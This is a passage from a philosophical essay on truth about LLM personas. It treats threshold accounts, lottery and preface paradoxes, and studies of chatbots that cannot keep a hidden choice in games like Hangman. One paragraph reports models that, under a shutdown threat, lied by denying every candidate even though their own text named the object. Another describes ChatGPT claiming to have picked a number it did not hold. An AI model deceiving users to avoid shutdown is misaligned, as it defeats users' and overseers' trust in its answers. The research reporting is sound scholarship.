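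The 17 models date from May 2024 to April 2025, so they are well behind current models. In one of a few newer tests, Kuhn (2026), in *There is no one there*, played a version with numbers up to 100 at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. Kuhn replayed the same conversation with different first questions, and Mistral's answers put its number above 50 in one copy but not in another. Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results.

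At temperature zero, each answer has a probability of 0 or 1, so two incompatible claims both had an answer probability of 1, which no single distribution allows. But the result doesn't show whether the answers would be consistent at the settings people normally use. A commenter on Kuhn's post proposed the right test, collecting answers from many copies and checking whether any one distribution over the numbers could explain them all.

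In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run contains the same text, so the network is in exactly the same state. One run can't contain a hidden choice of option 3 while another contains option 8. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten.

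The results changed once a choice was in the text. When the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, about 99.9% of the answer probability went to option 8. In another condition, the program sampled an option from the model and added it to the text, and later answers matched that option in about 99% of cases. Shanahan and colleagues' picture of superposition predicts this result, which shows that the models can answer consistently with a secret choice when the text states it.

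Separate yes/no answers are also more consistent with each other when the model's choice is written in the conversation. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play a version of 20 questions in which the model writes its chosen object in a labelled field at every turn. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. Under neutral instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B never denied every candidate, though the rules' warning that doing so would make the game invalid may have helped prevent it.

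When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen denied every candidate in 42% of games and Gemini in about 27%, although their own text named the object. In these games, an answer probability would be a poor guide to the truth simply because the character has an object and lies about it.

None of these newer tests adds up the yes-answers for every option when the choice is unwritten, so we don't know whether current models would still deny all ten numbers. There is some reason to expect improvement. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated probability for an event with the belief researchers inferred from its many other answers. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, while weak models did much worse. But those beliefs were about events, not about a persona's unwritten secrets.

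### Why a chatbot can't hold a secret in Hangman

A better model might not solve the underlying problem. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that some tasks are impossible for any system that sees only the public conversation. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. After each guess, the host has to say whether the letter is in the word and, if so, where.

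Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "closet", and the player asks whether the word contains an "a". A host who picked "planet" has to say yes, and a host who picked "closet" has to say no. A system whose only input is the conversation has the same probability of answering yes in both cases, so it can't be certain to answer correctly in both. Choosing the reply at random doesn't help, because the random choice doesn't depend on which word was picked.

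The theorem applies only to secrets that could have been different. A host that always chooses the word "planet" would pass the test as Baldelli and colleagues define it, since its answers would fit a fixed word that the player hasn't yet worked out. Similarly, a developer has no problem if every copy of Mira comes from Brest, but has to store her home town somewhere if it should vary from user to user.

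The researchers tested four open models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from the Qwen3 family, on Hangman and on a medical exercise in which the model picks a hidden illness and answers questions about symptoms. After four turns, they copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The candidates were the revealed secret and four alternatives that also fitted the conversation. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed secret and deny the rest. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models, from 50 runs each.

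| What the model could see | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Conversation and memories retrieved from it | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Conversation and all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Conversation and private notes, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The models failed in four ways. Some gave the secret away during play. Some confirmed the revealed secret but also confirmed an alternative, some denied the revealed secret and confirmed a different one, and some denied all five candidates. GPT-OSS 120B failed in opposite ways, often confirming several words in Hangman but tending to deny every illness. In a further check on this model in Hangman, copying the conversation after two, six or eight turns made little difference.

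These failures are weaker evidence of conflicting probabilities than the totals in the number game. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 100 words that fit the board. It should deny any particular word 99% of the time, so it will usually deny all five candidates even though its probabilities are fully consistent. The Hangman test shows whether a model has settled on one secret. We would need the probability that it says yes to each possible word to find out whether its answers come from a single distribution.

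Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman briefly on commercial chatbots in November 2025, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three claimed to have a word, then admitted when pressed that none was stored in the conversation. Gemini displayed a summary of its private reasoning, which showed that it chose "galaxy" at the start. When the user asked about the letter A, its new reasoning gave the word as "jungle", and it replied that there was no A.

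### The host that never chooses

A year later, voice assistants still had this problem. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) report five games of Bulls-and-Cows they played with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are only 27,216 such numbers, so a computer can check after every answer which ones are still possible.

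In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number and then contradicted itself, first at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The player guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. In four games, ChatGPT named a number when the player gave up and asked for it, each time contradicting most of its own answers. In the remaining game, it said it had forgotten the number. Five games from one account are a small sample, but the transcripts are public and each contradiction can be checked by arithmetic.

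Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that have no number. A host that ignores its earlier answers contradicts itself in 79% of games by turn 5. A host that takes them into account on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games. The simulated host that best matched ChatGPT took them into account on about 30% of turns, although the true figure could be as high as 60% because there were so few games.

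Another of their hosts never contradicts itself. Before each answer, it lists the numbers that fit all its earlier answers, picks one at random, and scores the guess against it. It then discards that number and picks again on the next turn. Its games have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest host who picks a number at random and keeps it, so a player can't tell from the results which host they are facing. In the simulations, games with either host took 5.92 guesses on average.

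This host is a working version of the chatbot that Shanahan and colleagues describe, and it produces a perfect lottery case. At the start, "The number is not 73685" has a probability of about 0.99996. The same is true of the denial for each of the other 27,215 numbers, so every denial passes the threshold.

The honest host gives the same answers with the same probabilities, but one of its denials is false because it has a number. So the threshold account can treat the two hosts differently only if the context for its probabilities includes anything the system has stored privately, as well as what the user can see.

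To let players check that a number exists, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a commitment protocol:

1. A server draws the number along with a random string, and stores both where the model can't read them.
2. Before the first guess, the server publishes a hash of the two. This is a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the number and the string, but from which nobody can feasibly work out the number or find a different number that matches.
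3. Ordinary code, not the model, scores each guess.
4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the string, and the player checks them against the fingerprint.

The protocol also rules out a host that always chooses the answer that leaves the most possible numbers. That host never contradicts itself either, but it made the simulated games 41% longer. A developer could store Mira's home town in a similar way, so that there would be a right answer before anyone asked. This would remove that lottery case, but the developer would have to do the same for every other question the description leaves open.

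Some systems can now also keep such facts privately in the reasoning that many models write out before they reply. Systems have often discarded this reasoning at the end of the turn, which is why Gemini could switch from "galaxy" to "jungle". According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers carry it forward. OpenAI doesn't document whether any reasoning survives between turns in the default voice service they tested. Judging by the pass rates of 82–98% in Hangman, keeping the reasoning should help a great deal, but only if the model writes its choice down, and few models will have any reason to decide on Mira's home town while helping someone with a recipe.

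### Favourite answers

Real models often strongly favour certain answers, which can prevent a lottery case about a single question, as the preference for Brest did for Odile's home town. In the number game, most of the models that ever said yes favoured 7. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" most often, while GPT-OSS 20B preferred "python".

Favourite answers are less likely to prevent lottery cases when claims are detailed. Suppose Mira's descriptions answer ten independent questions about her, and each question has a favourite answer with a probability of 0.6. Even the most probable combination of ten answers then has a probability of only about 0.006. So for each possible combination, it counts as true that Mira doesn't have it, even though every description gives her one of them. Such cases should be common in real models unless the answers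 are very closely linked.

### Do a persona's traits fail together?

For preface cases, researchers have measured how stable single traits are much more thoroughly than how often several traits fail together.

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned personas to five open models and ran each of them five times. Each persona had an occupation, a mood, a political stance or a set of personality traits. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to questions, some in short conversations. GPT-4o judged which traits the open-ended responses expressed. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the results, which is 0 if a persona always gets the same label and 1 if every label is equally common. For a trait with two possible labels, a 90–10 split gives an entropy of about 0.47.

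Traits that nobody had assigned were sometimes very stable. When Llama 3.3 70B played personas defined only by their occupation, such as a nurse or an economist, the average entropy of their personality traits was 0.16. The average for their political views was 0.74, close to the entropy of an 80–20 split. So many unassigned personality traits would probably pass a threshold of 0.9, while many political views would be unsettled. These averages cover several traits and tasks, so a few traits could be unstable even when the average entropy is low.

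A long list of such stable traits could produce a preface case, unless the traits tend to fail together. Reusens and colleagues found that the models had difficulty playing antagonistic or careless characters and tended towards more socially desirable traits. If a surly, disorganised persona lapses into the model's usual manner, it may become friendly and careful in the same reply, so that both traits fail at once.

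Research on models' internal activity also suggests that traits move together. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activity of three open models while they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant. The researchers used this difference to define a direction in the network's activity, the Assistant Axis. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" lie towards the other. A model that moves along the axis should therefore gain and lose several traits at once.

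Such movement happens in ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. So a trait that is true of an assistant during a coding session may be unsettled, or even false, an hour into a conversation about grief.

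Both studies make it doubtful that traits fail independently, as Mira's 45 traits did in the simplest example. Real personas are probably closer to the version in which Mira sometimes slips into a different character. But neither study reports how often a whole list of traits occurs together in the same sample. Lu and colleagues compare different roles and average positions, not repeated descriptions of one persona. Reusens and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every trait in each open-ended response, so joint frequencies could be calculated from those labels, but the published results treat the traits separately.

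The missing measurement would be fairly simple. A researcher would have the model write 1,000 descriptions of a persona, each covering the same list of traits, and calculate the share that include every trait. If that share were near 0.9, its standard error would be about 0.01. Shuffling the order of the traits would show how much early answers influence later ones, and repeating the test after different conversations would show the effect of drift.

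The main difficulty would be mistakes by whoever judges the descriptions. Suppose Mira has all 45 traits in every description, but the judge wrongly marks each trait as missing 2% of the time, independently of the others. Each trait would appear to have a probability of 0.98, and the conjunction only 0.40. The researcher would report a preface case that resulted entirely from the judge's mistakes. This worry is realistic because GPT-4o's labels in the study by Reusens and colleagues agreed with human ones well but far from perfectly, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Having the judge rate the same descriptions twice would show how much of the apparent variation is random error.

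## Can a better choice of threshold prevent the failures?

The contradictory truths about Mira's home town arose with a threshold of 0.9. Each denial had a probability of 0.95, so a threshold of 0.96 would have excluded them all. Researchers who study voting have worked out how high a threshold must be to rule out contradictions. We can apply their results by treating each sampled description of a persona as a voter.

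### Descriptions as voters

"Mira is patient" has a description probability of 0.95 when it holds in 95% of the descriptions. If we count each description in which a claim holds as a vote for that claim, the threshold account amounts to a separate supermajority vote on each claim.

In *Local Supermajorities*, Cariani (2015) proves that shares of votes obey the laws of probability if every voter is consistent and has an opinion on every claim. A completed questionnaire about Mira meets both conditions unless its answers contradict each other. The separate yes/no answers in the number game often don't meet them, since no group of consistent voters could have produced those answers.

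Majority voting can produce contradictory results even when every voter is consistent. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) describes a government whose three members vote on three claims: that a foreign country has weapons of mass destruction, that the government should act against that country, and that it should act if and only if the country has such weapons. The first member accepts all three claims. The second accepts only the second claim and rejects the other two. The third accepts only the third claim and rejects the other two. By two votes to one, the government then holds that the country has no such weapons, that it should act if and only if the country has them, and that it should act. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

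Philip Pettit suggested requiring more than a simple majority. If a claim needs support from 70% of voters, a group of consistent voters can't accept p, q and "not both p and q" together. But List (2014), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, shows that with a fourth claim the group can again accept an inconsistent set. Suppose there are four descriptions of Mira. In each of the first three, she lacks a different one of her first three traits (patience, generosity and a fondness for dogs), and in the fourth she has all three. Each trait gets 75% of the votes, and so does the claim that she lacks at least one of them.

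This is a preface case with only four descriptions. In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn explain why the two puzzles in their title are so similar. They treat each possible outcome of a fair lottery as a member of parliament who accepts exactly the claims that are true in that outcome. A lottery with 20 tickets gives a parliament of 20, in which one member thinks ticket 7 will win and the other 19 think it will lose. The probability of any claim equals the share of members who accept it, which lets Douven and Romeijn translate theorems about lotteries into theorems about votes. They point out that theorems about votes might also teach us something about lotteries.

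### How high must the threshold be?

The most useful theorem for our purposes concerns minimally inconsistent sets, such as the 21 claims about Mira's home town, which become consistent if we remove any one of them. Let k be the size of the largest such set that we can build from the claims under discussion and their negations. Dietrich and List prove that the claims that pass are certain to be consistent if the threshold t satisfies

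$$t > \frac{k-1}{k}$$

We can prove this in four steps, using shortfalls:

1. Suppose the claims that pass contradict each other. If we discard claims one at a time for as long as the contradiction survives, we end up with a minimally inconsistent set. It has at most k members.
2. Each of these claims holds in more than (k − 1)/k of the descriptions, so it fails in less than 1/k of them.
3. Even if no two of the claims ever fail together, the descriptions in which at least one fails make up less than k × 1/k, or less than all of them.
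4. All the claims therefore hold together in at least one description. But that description would contradict itself, and we assumed that every description is consistent.

A lower threshold can't give the same guarantee. For a minimally inconsistent set of k claims, we can divide the descriptions into k equal groups, with a different claim false in each group and the rest true. Every description is consistent, because dropping one claim removes the contradiction, yet each claim is true in exactly (k − 1)/k of the descriptions.

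For Mira's home town, k is 21, so the threshold must be above 20/21, or about 0.952. The denials then fall just below it, and the only remaining truth is that she is from one of the 20 towns. This is the result we wanted, since the model gives no town a higher probability than another.

In Mira's case, any threshold above 0.95 would prevent the contradiction. The guarantee requires a slightly higher threshold because it also covers characters whom the model occasionally places in none of the 20 towns. It also holds when the probabilities are estimated from a small sample, such as 100 descriptions, as long as each description is consistent. A researcher who applies the higher threshold to such a sample may misjudge some claims through sampling error, but will never report contradictory claims about Mira's home town as true.

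We could also set different thresholds for different claims. Dietrich and List's more general condition requires that, in every minimally inconsistent set, the amounts by which the thresholds fall below 1 add up to less than 1. We could require 0.96 for each denial and only 0.9 for the claim that Mira is from one of the towns, since 20 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.9. But we can't keep the threshold of 0.9 for all her traits, because her 45 traits and the claim that she lacks at least one of them form a minimally inconsistent set of 46 claims. If these claims share a threshold, it must be above 45/46, or about 0.978. Every trait with a probability of 0.95 then becomes unsettled.

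### Why consequences can still go missing

A higher threshold can prevent contradictions without restoring conjunction closure. Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and Mira is impatient in 1% of the descriptions and mean in a different 1%. "Mira is patient" and "Mira is generous" are both true, but "Mira is patient and generous" has probability 0.98 and is unsettled. We can build the same kind of example for any threshold below 1 by having Mira lack each trait in a different set of descriptions.

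Dietrich and List prove that if all claims share one threshold, only unanimity guarantees that everything that follows from the accepted claims is accepted too. Unanimity works because any description in which several claims hold also contains whatever follows from them. The only exception is a list of claims so loosely connected that no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members. A list of separate traits and their negations would qualify, but it would no longer do so if "Mira is patient and generous" were added.

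Requiring all samples to agree doesn't fit easily with the threshold account, which sets its threshold below 1 to allow for the occasional stray sample. But even the weaker aim of avoiding contradictions requires a threshold closer to 1 as we ask more questions.

Suppose our questions about Mira distinguish N complete possibilities, and we consider every claim we can build from the answers. Each claim in a minimally inconsistent set must rule out at least one possibility that no other claim in the set rules out, or we could drop it and the set would still be inconsistent. The set therefore has at most N members. The denials of all N possibilities form a minimally inconsistent set with exactly N members, so k = N.

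Ten independent yes/no questions distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so preventing the failures requires a threshold above 1,023/1,024, or about 0.99902. With 1,000 descriptions, a single one that contradicts a claim would lower the claim's probability to 0.999 and leave it unsettled, so the threshold would require all the descriptions to agree. Twenty questions would have the same effect with a million descriptions.

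List makes the same point about a person who adopts only beliefs that a large enough majority of others share. As the number of topics grows, the majority needed to avoid contradictions approaches unanimity. He also proposes a weaker standard that rules out only contradictions among a few claims, but some larger sets of truths about Mira could still be contradictory.

### Letting the votes set the threshold

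The threshold that guarantees consistency is set for the worst possible pattern of votes, so it can be higher than the actual votes require. Cariani gives an example in which 60% of a group accept A, B and "A and B", while the other 40% reject all three. The largest minimally inconsistent set has three members, so the safe threshold is just above two thirds, and the group accepts nothing. Yet it would be consistent for the group to accept all three, as the majority does.

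One of the earlier versions of Mira has the same problem. In 95% of samples she has all 45 traits, and in the rest the model writes a different character who has none of them. With a threshold of 0.9, every trait is true of her and so is their conjunction. The safe threshold of 45/46 would make none of these claims true, even though a threshold of 0.9 produces no contradiction here.

Cariani therefore examines two rules that set the threshold based on the votes. The first uses the lowest threshold, from one half upwards, at which the accepted claims are consistent. The second also requires the accepted claims to include every claim under discussion that follows from them.

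Cariani shows how the rules differ with an example of seven voters. Here they are seven descriptions of Mira:

| Descriptions | Patient? | Generous? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |

"Patient" and "generous" each get five votes out of seven, and "not both" gets four. With a threshold of 4/7, all three claims pass, and together they are contradictory. If we raise the threshold slightly, only "patient" and "generous" pass. The first rule stops there and makes each trait true, although in most of the descriptions she lacks at least one of them. The second rule can't stop there because the conjunction "patient and generous" hasn't passed. It has to raise the threshold above 5/7, where nothing passes, so it makes nothing true.

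Under either rule, a claim can become true without gaining any votes. Suppose Mira is patient and generous in one description, only patient in a second, and only generous in a third. "Patient", "generous" and "not both" get two votes each, so none of them is true. If she is instead neither in the third description, "patient" still has two votes, but it becomes true, along with "not generous" and "not both".

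Cariani discusses a case like this because a voter would gain by misrepresenting an opinion. That danger doesn't arise for personas, since nobody samples descriptions to sway the result. Still, it is strange that whether Mira is patient should depend on how often the model describes her as generous.

### Leitgeb's stable sets

Cariani also proves that the second rule matches a theory that philosopher Hannes Leitgeb developed for belief, as long as we consider every claim that we can build from the possibilities. Leitgeb's stability theory lets the threshold depend on how probability is spread over the possibilities. A set S of possibilities is stable if its total probability is 1, or if each possibility inside it is more probable than everything outside it together:

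$$P(w) > P(\text{outside } S) \quad \text{for every possibility } w \text{ in } S$$

The theory sets the threshold at the probability of a stable set S. A claim that rules out some possibility w in S has probability at most 1 − P(w). Since w is more probable than everything outside S combined, 1 − P(w) is less than 1 − P(outside S), which is the probability of S. The claim therefore falls below the threshold, so only claims that hold throughout S can pass. If two claims hold throughout S, so does their conjunction.

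There may be several stable sets. In the version that Cariani matches with his second rule, the smallest one sets the threshold, which would make it true that Odile drinks tea if 51% of her descriptions included it. To keep nearly even questions open, we can instead use the smallest stable set with a probability of at least 0.9. The argument above works for any stable set, so conjunction closure still holds.

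Mira's 20 towns are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.05. If a set leaves out even one town, the probability outside it is at least 0.05, and no town inside has a higher probability than that. The only stable set is therefore the full set of 20, so the threshold is 1 and no denial of a single town is true.

The result changes if the only question is whether Mira is from town 1. There are then just two possibilities, "town 1" at 0.05 and "elsewhere" at 0.95. The second forms a stable set by itself, so it is true that she is not from town 1. The table shows what happens between these extremes:

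| Question | Probabilities | What is true of Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 or elsewhere? | 0.05, 0.95 | She is not from town 1. |
| Town 1, town 2 or elsewhere? | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | She is from neither town 1 nor town 2. |
| Town 1, town 2, town 3 or elsewhere? | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | Only that one of these answers is right. |
| Which of the 20 towns? | 0.05 each | Only that she is from one of them. |

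In the third row, "elsewhere" alone is stable, but its probability is below 0.9. If we add only one or two of the named towns, the result isn't stable, because what remains outside is at least as probable as each town inside. We therefore have to add all three.

### May the truth depend on the question?

This kind of dependence seems reasonable for belief. Someone deciding whether to mention town 1 to Mira doesn't need to distinguish the other 19 towns, but someone guessing her home town does.

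*A Lottery Paradox for Counterfactuals Without Agglomeration* (Leitgeb, 2014) also derives a similar paradox for the truth of statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, given the chances of various outcomes. Leitgeb favours the solution that what counts as a proposition depends on the context. A defender of the threshold account could say the same about Mira. If 20 users each ask about a different town, each denial is true relative to that user's question. We can't combine the denials into a contradiction, just as we can't combine "it is raining" said in Brest with "it is not raining" said in Marseille.

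But the weather itself differs between Brest and Marseille. When we add town 3 to the question, it stops being true that Mira is not from town 1, even though no description of her has changed. In the original threshold account, truth could also change during a conversation, but only because new text changed the probabilities, whereas here it can change just because we draw one more distinction.

Unrelated questions can have the same effect. Suppose 92% of Mira's descriptions now give her home town as Brest and 8% give it as Marseille. If we ask only about her home town, "Brest" is stable, and it is true that she is from there. Now suppose we also ask for her month of birth, and all 12 months are equally likely whichever town she is from. Each combination of Brest and a month has a probability of about 0.077, which is less than the total of 0.08 for Marseille, so the 12 Brest combinations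 no longer form a stable set. No other set short of all 24 combinations is stable either, so it is now unsettled which town she is from.

A defender could avoid such shifts by fixing one list of questions for each persona, but the list would have to be short. The combinations of answers outside a stable set can never have more total probability than the most probable combination inside it. In the earlier example of ten independent questions, where the most probable answer to each has a probability of 0.6, the most probable combination has a probability of about 0.006. Any stable set must therefore contain more than 99% of the probability. The stability theory restores the rule for "and", but it leaves a persona described in any detail with few truths beyond those on which nearly all the samples agree.

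I think this makes the theory much more plausible for belief than for truth about a persona. A person can reasonably ignore birthdays when thinking about home towns, but a biographer has to consider both.

### Could any formal rule do better?

Another approach is to keep a fixed threshold but make exceptions for claims that resemble those about lottery tickets. John Pollock proposed one such rule for belief, on which a sufficiently probable claim is acceptable unless it belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of claims that are all sufficiently probable. This rule excludes the denials about Mira's 20 towns, but Douven and Williamson (2006) show in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* that it also excludes almost every other claim.

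Suppose "Mira is patient" has a probability of 0.95. For each of the 20 equally likely towns, consider the claim "Mira is impatient or she is not from this town". Each such claim is at least as probable as "she is not from this town" alone, so it passes the threshold too. Since Mira must be from one of the towns, all 20 claims can be true only if she is impatient. "Mira is patient" therefore belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of probable claims, and the rule excludes it. We can use the same construction to exclude any claim that is probable but not certain. Douven and Williamson show that related proposals by Sharon Ryan and by Douven himself fail in the same way.

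They then prove a more general result. Call a condition structural if swapping equally probable possibilities never affects which claims meet it. Every condition that we can define using only logic and probability is structural, however complicated it is. Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, all equally probable, and that some structural condition is enough to make a claim acceptable. The argument, restated for truth, is then:

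1. Suppose a claim with a probability below 1 meets the condition. It must rule out at least one possibility. For example, "Mira is not from town 1" rules out town 1.
2. Swap that possibility with any other, such as town 7. The result is a claim that rules out the other possibility, in this case "Mira is not from town 7".
3. Because the condition is structural, the new claim meets it too and is also true.
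4. We can do this for every possibility. Given conjunction closure, it is then true that none of the possibilities holds, which is a contradiction.

So if we keep conjunction closure and all the possibilities are equally probable, no structural condition can make a claim about Mira true unless the claim is certain. Leitgeb's theory is consistent with this result. It makes "not from town 1" true only after we merge some of the other towns into one possibility, such as "elsewhere", so that the possibilities are no longer equally probable.

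Douven and Williamson also consider a weaker principle, which lets us join two acceptable claims only if they are consistent with each other. This helps very little, because we could still join the claims that Mira is not from each of 19 towns and conclude that she is from the twentieth, which has a probability of 0.05. By symmetry, we could conclude the same about each of the other towns.

Chandler (2010), in *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, replies that the general result shows less than Douven and Williamson think. On Chandler's view, it precisely characterises the claims that behave like tickets in a lottery where every ticket is equally likely to win. A rule could therefore exclude those claims and still accept others. This seems right as far as it goes. When every possibility is equally probable, any claim short of certainty is equivalent to the claim that the winner is in some particular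 group of tickets, and perhaps nothing of this kind should be true of Mira. But a rule could still accept "Odile is from Brest" when the model gives Brest a much higher probability than the alternatives. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, similarly argues that some probabilistic conditions on justified belief escape the problem.

How much this helps depends on whether the probabilities stay unequal when we describe the possibilities in more detail. Douven and Williamson say that their possibilities need only be specific enough to answer the questions that matter in a given case. Smith objects in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces* that even these questions may have infinitely many answers, and that the answers may not be equally probable. Smith's own version of the theorem doesn't require finitely many possibilities or equal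 probabilities. It applies where we can always divide a possibility into less probable ones by adding detail.

If Mira is from Brest in 92% of her descriptions, for example, we could use such details to divide all the possibilities into 100 equally probable parts, 92 with Brest and 8 without. These parts are like the tickets in a fair lottery, and "Mira is from Brest" means that one of 92 particular tickets will win, so the original argument applies.

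Smith's theorem covers only conditions that a claim still meets when we ignore some distinctions between possibilities. All the proposals that Douven and Williamson criticise have this property, and so does the stability theory when it uses the smallest stable set. Smith admits that someone could devise a rule without it, but finds it hard to see what would motivate one. He also notes that no version of the theorem can cover every probability distribution. A model's descriptions have a limited length, so we can't divide them forever, but the example of Mira's birthday shows that one ordinary question can be enough to cause a failure.

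These theorems don't apply to rules that use more than logic and probability. One such rule is to consider claims in a fixed order and let earlier decisions constrain later ones. Dietrich and List show that this procedure never produces a contradiction, though its results can depend on the order. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and we first accept that Mira is from one of the 20 towns. We then consider the claims that she is not from town 1, not from town 2, and so on. We accept the first 19, and it follows that she is from town 20. If we had started from the other end, we would have concluded that she is from town 1. Dietrich and List prove that, with a single threshold, the order is guaranteed not to matter only if we require unanimity or the claims have almost no logical connections. Those are the same conditions under which an ordinary vote would have worked.

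A rule could also depend on what the claims are about, as Douven and Romeijn think voting rules will have to. For instance, we might let high probability make only positive claims true, such as "Mira is from Brest" or "Mira is patient". The 20 denials would then not count as true. Neither would "Mira lacks at least one of these traits", so the preface case would no longer produce a contradiction. But conjunction closure would still fail, because each of the 45 independent traits would be true of her while their conjunction would not.

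## Could truth about a persona do without conjunction?

A defender of the threshold account could accept the loss of conjunction closure and argue that we never needed it. On this view, it is true that Mira is patient, true that she is generous and true that she is fond of dogs, but it is a separate question whether she is all three. Several philosophers defend the corresponding view about belief.

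### Rational beliefs that cannot all be true

Kyburg gave up the conjunction principle for belief but kept two weaker rules. We should not accept a statement that contradicts itself, and if we accept a statement, we should accept whatever follows from it alone. The threshold account satisfies both rules if each description is consistent.

It can be a mistake to insist that reasonable beliefs all be consistent with one another. Suppose a surveyor takes 1,000 measurements with an instrument that is accurate to within a millimetre 99% of the time. The surveyor can reasonably rely on each measurement and also expect about ten of them to be off by more than a millimetre. To make these beliefs consistent, the surveyor would have to stop relying on some measurements, with no reason to pick one over another.

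Richard Foley, who named the Lockean thesis, argues that it is often reasonable to follow a strategy that we know can't turn out perfectly. An investor may buy shares in fifty companies while expecting a few to fail. Similarly, it can be reasonable for people to hold beliefs they know are inconsistent, even though they know that at least one is false and that they have therefore fallen short of the ideal of believing only truths.

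Foley argues that even if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, showing that people contradict themselves can still refute them, depending on how many beliefs are involved. If three beliefs can't all be true, the amounts by which their probabilities fall short of 1 add up to at least 1. At least one of the beliefs therefore has a probability of two thirds or less, which is a good reason to give one up. But each of a million beliefs that can't all be true may still have a probability of 0.999999.

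In 1999, James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens used the two paradoxes to work out what someone's beliefs reveal about their threshold. Suppose we ask a person about fair lotteries of different sizes, and the smallest in which they believe of each ticket that it will lose has m tickets. Their threshold t must then satisfy

$$\frac{m-2}{m-1} < t \leq \frac{m-1}{m}$$

Someone with a threshold of 0.9 would start to have such beliefs in a lottery with ten tickets. In a preface case, suppose an author with that threshold believes each of 45 statements, and also believes that at least one of them is wrong. The statements' shortfalls from certainty must then add up to at least 0.9, an average of at least 0.02 each. On this approach, neither pattern of beliefs is a mistake, and we should expect both from someone who believes whatever they are confident enough of.

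The view still has defenders. In *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle*, Littlejohn (2024) argues against the principle that rational beliefs must be consistent. He addresses epistemologists who reject scepticism and respect "the separateness of propositions", roughly the idea that we should judge each claim on its own merits.

### How many claims does a contradiction take?

People who tolerate some inconsistency still object to believing both a claim and its negation. List suggests measuring how blatant an inconsistency is by the size of the smallest minimally inconsistent set among the person's beliefs. A claim and its negation make a set of two. "p", "if p then q" and "not q" make a set of three, which is a little less blatant. List imagines beliefs that conflict only when all 1,589 of them are taken together, which hardly seems blatant. He calls a set of beliefs k-consistent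 if no k or fewer of them are jointly inconsistent.

A fixed threshold t can guarantee k-consistency, even when larger sets of claims are contradictory, if it meets the previous section's condition that t is above (k − 1)/k. With a threshold of 0.9, k can be 9, because 8/9 is about 0.889. Nine truths about Mira can therefore never contradict each other. Each fails in at most 10% of her descriptions, so at least 10% of the descriptions must make all nine true. A threshold of 0.95 extends the guarantee to 19 claims, and 0.99 to 99.

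With a threshold of 0.9, ten truths can together be contradictory. Mira has 20 equally likely home towns, so "Mira is from neither town 3 nor town 4" has a probability of 0.90 and passes. So do the eight corresponding claims about towns 5 and 6, towns 7 and 8, and so on up to towns 19 and 20. "Mira is from one of towns 3 to 20" also has a probability of 0.90, but the other nine claims together rule out all of those towns.

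We previously needed 21 claims to get a contradiction from the same descriptions. List's measure therefore depends on how much content we put into each claim, and he admits that the measure is crude.

List also proves that the voters themselves need only be k-consistent. This is useful for real models, whose descriptions sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose a long biography of Mira contains dates that conflict only when we compare a dozen of them. The biography can still count as one of the descriptions without affecting the guarantee for nine claims.

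For belief, k-consistency is a sensible standard because nobody can check every combination of thousands of beliefs. That limit doesn't justify a contradiction among truths, since what is true of Mira shouldn't depend on how many claims anyone has time to compare. The guarantee still has some practical value, because a user who learns three or four truths about Mira will not find a contradiction among them, though fifty truths stored by an app might contain one.

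### An argument that doesn't rely on probability

Kyburg and Foley both rely on the fact that a reasonable belief can be false. But on the threshold account, any claim that passes the threshold is true, so their arguments don't carry over. Lissia's argument in *Against Belief Closure* might carry over, because its decisive example involves no probabilities.

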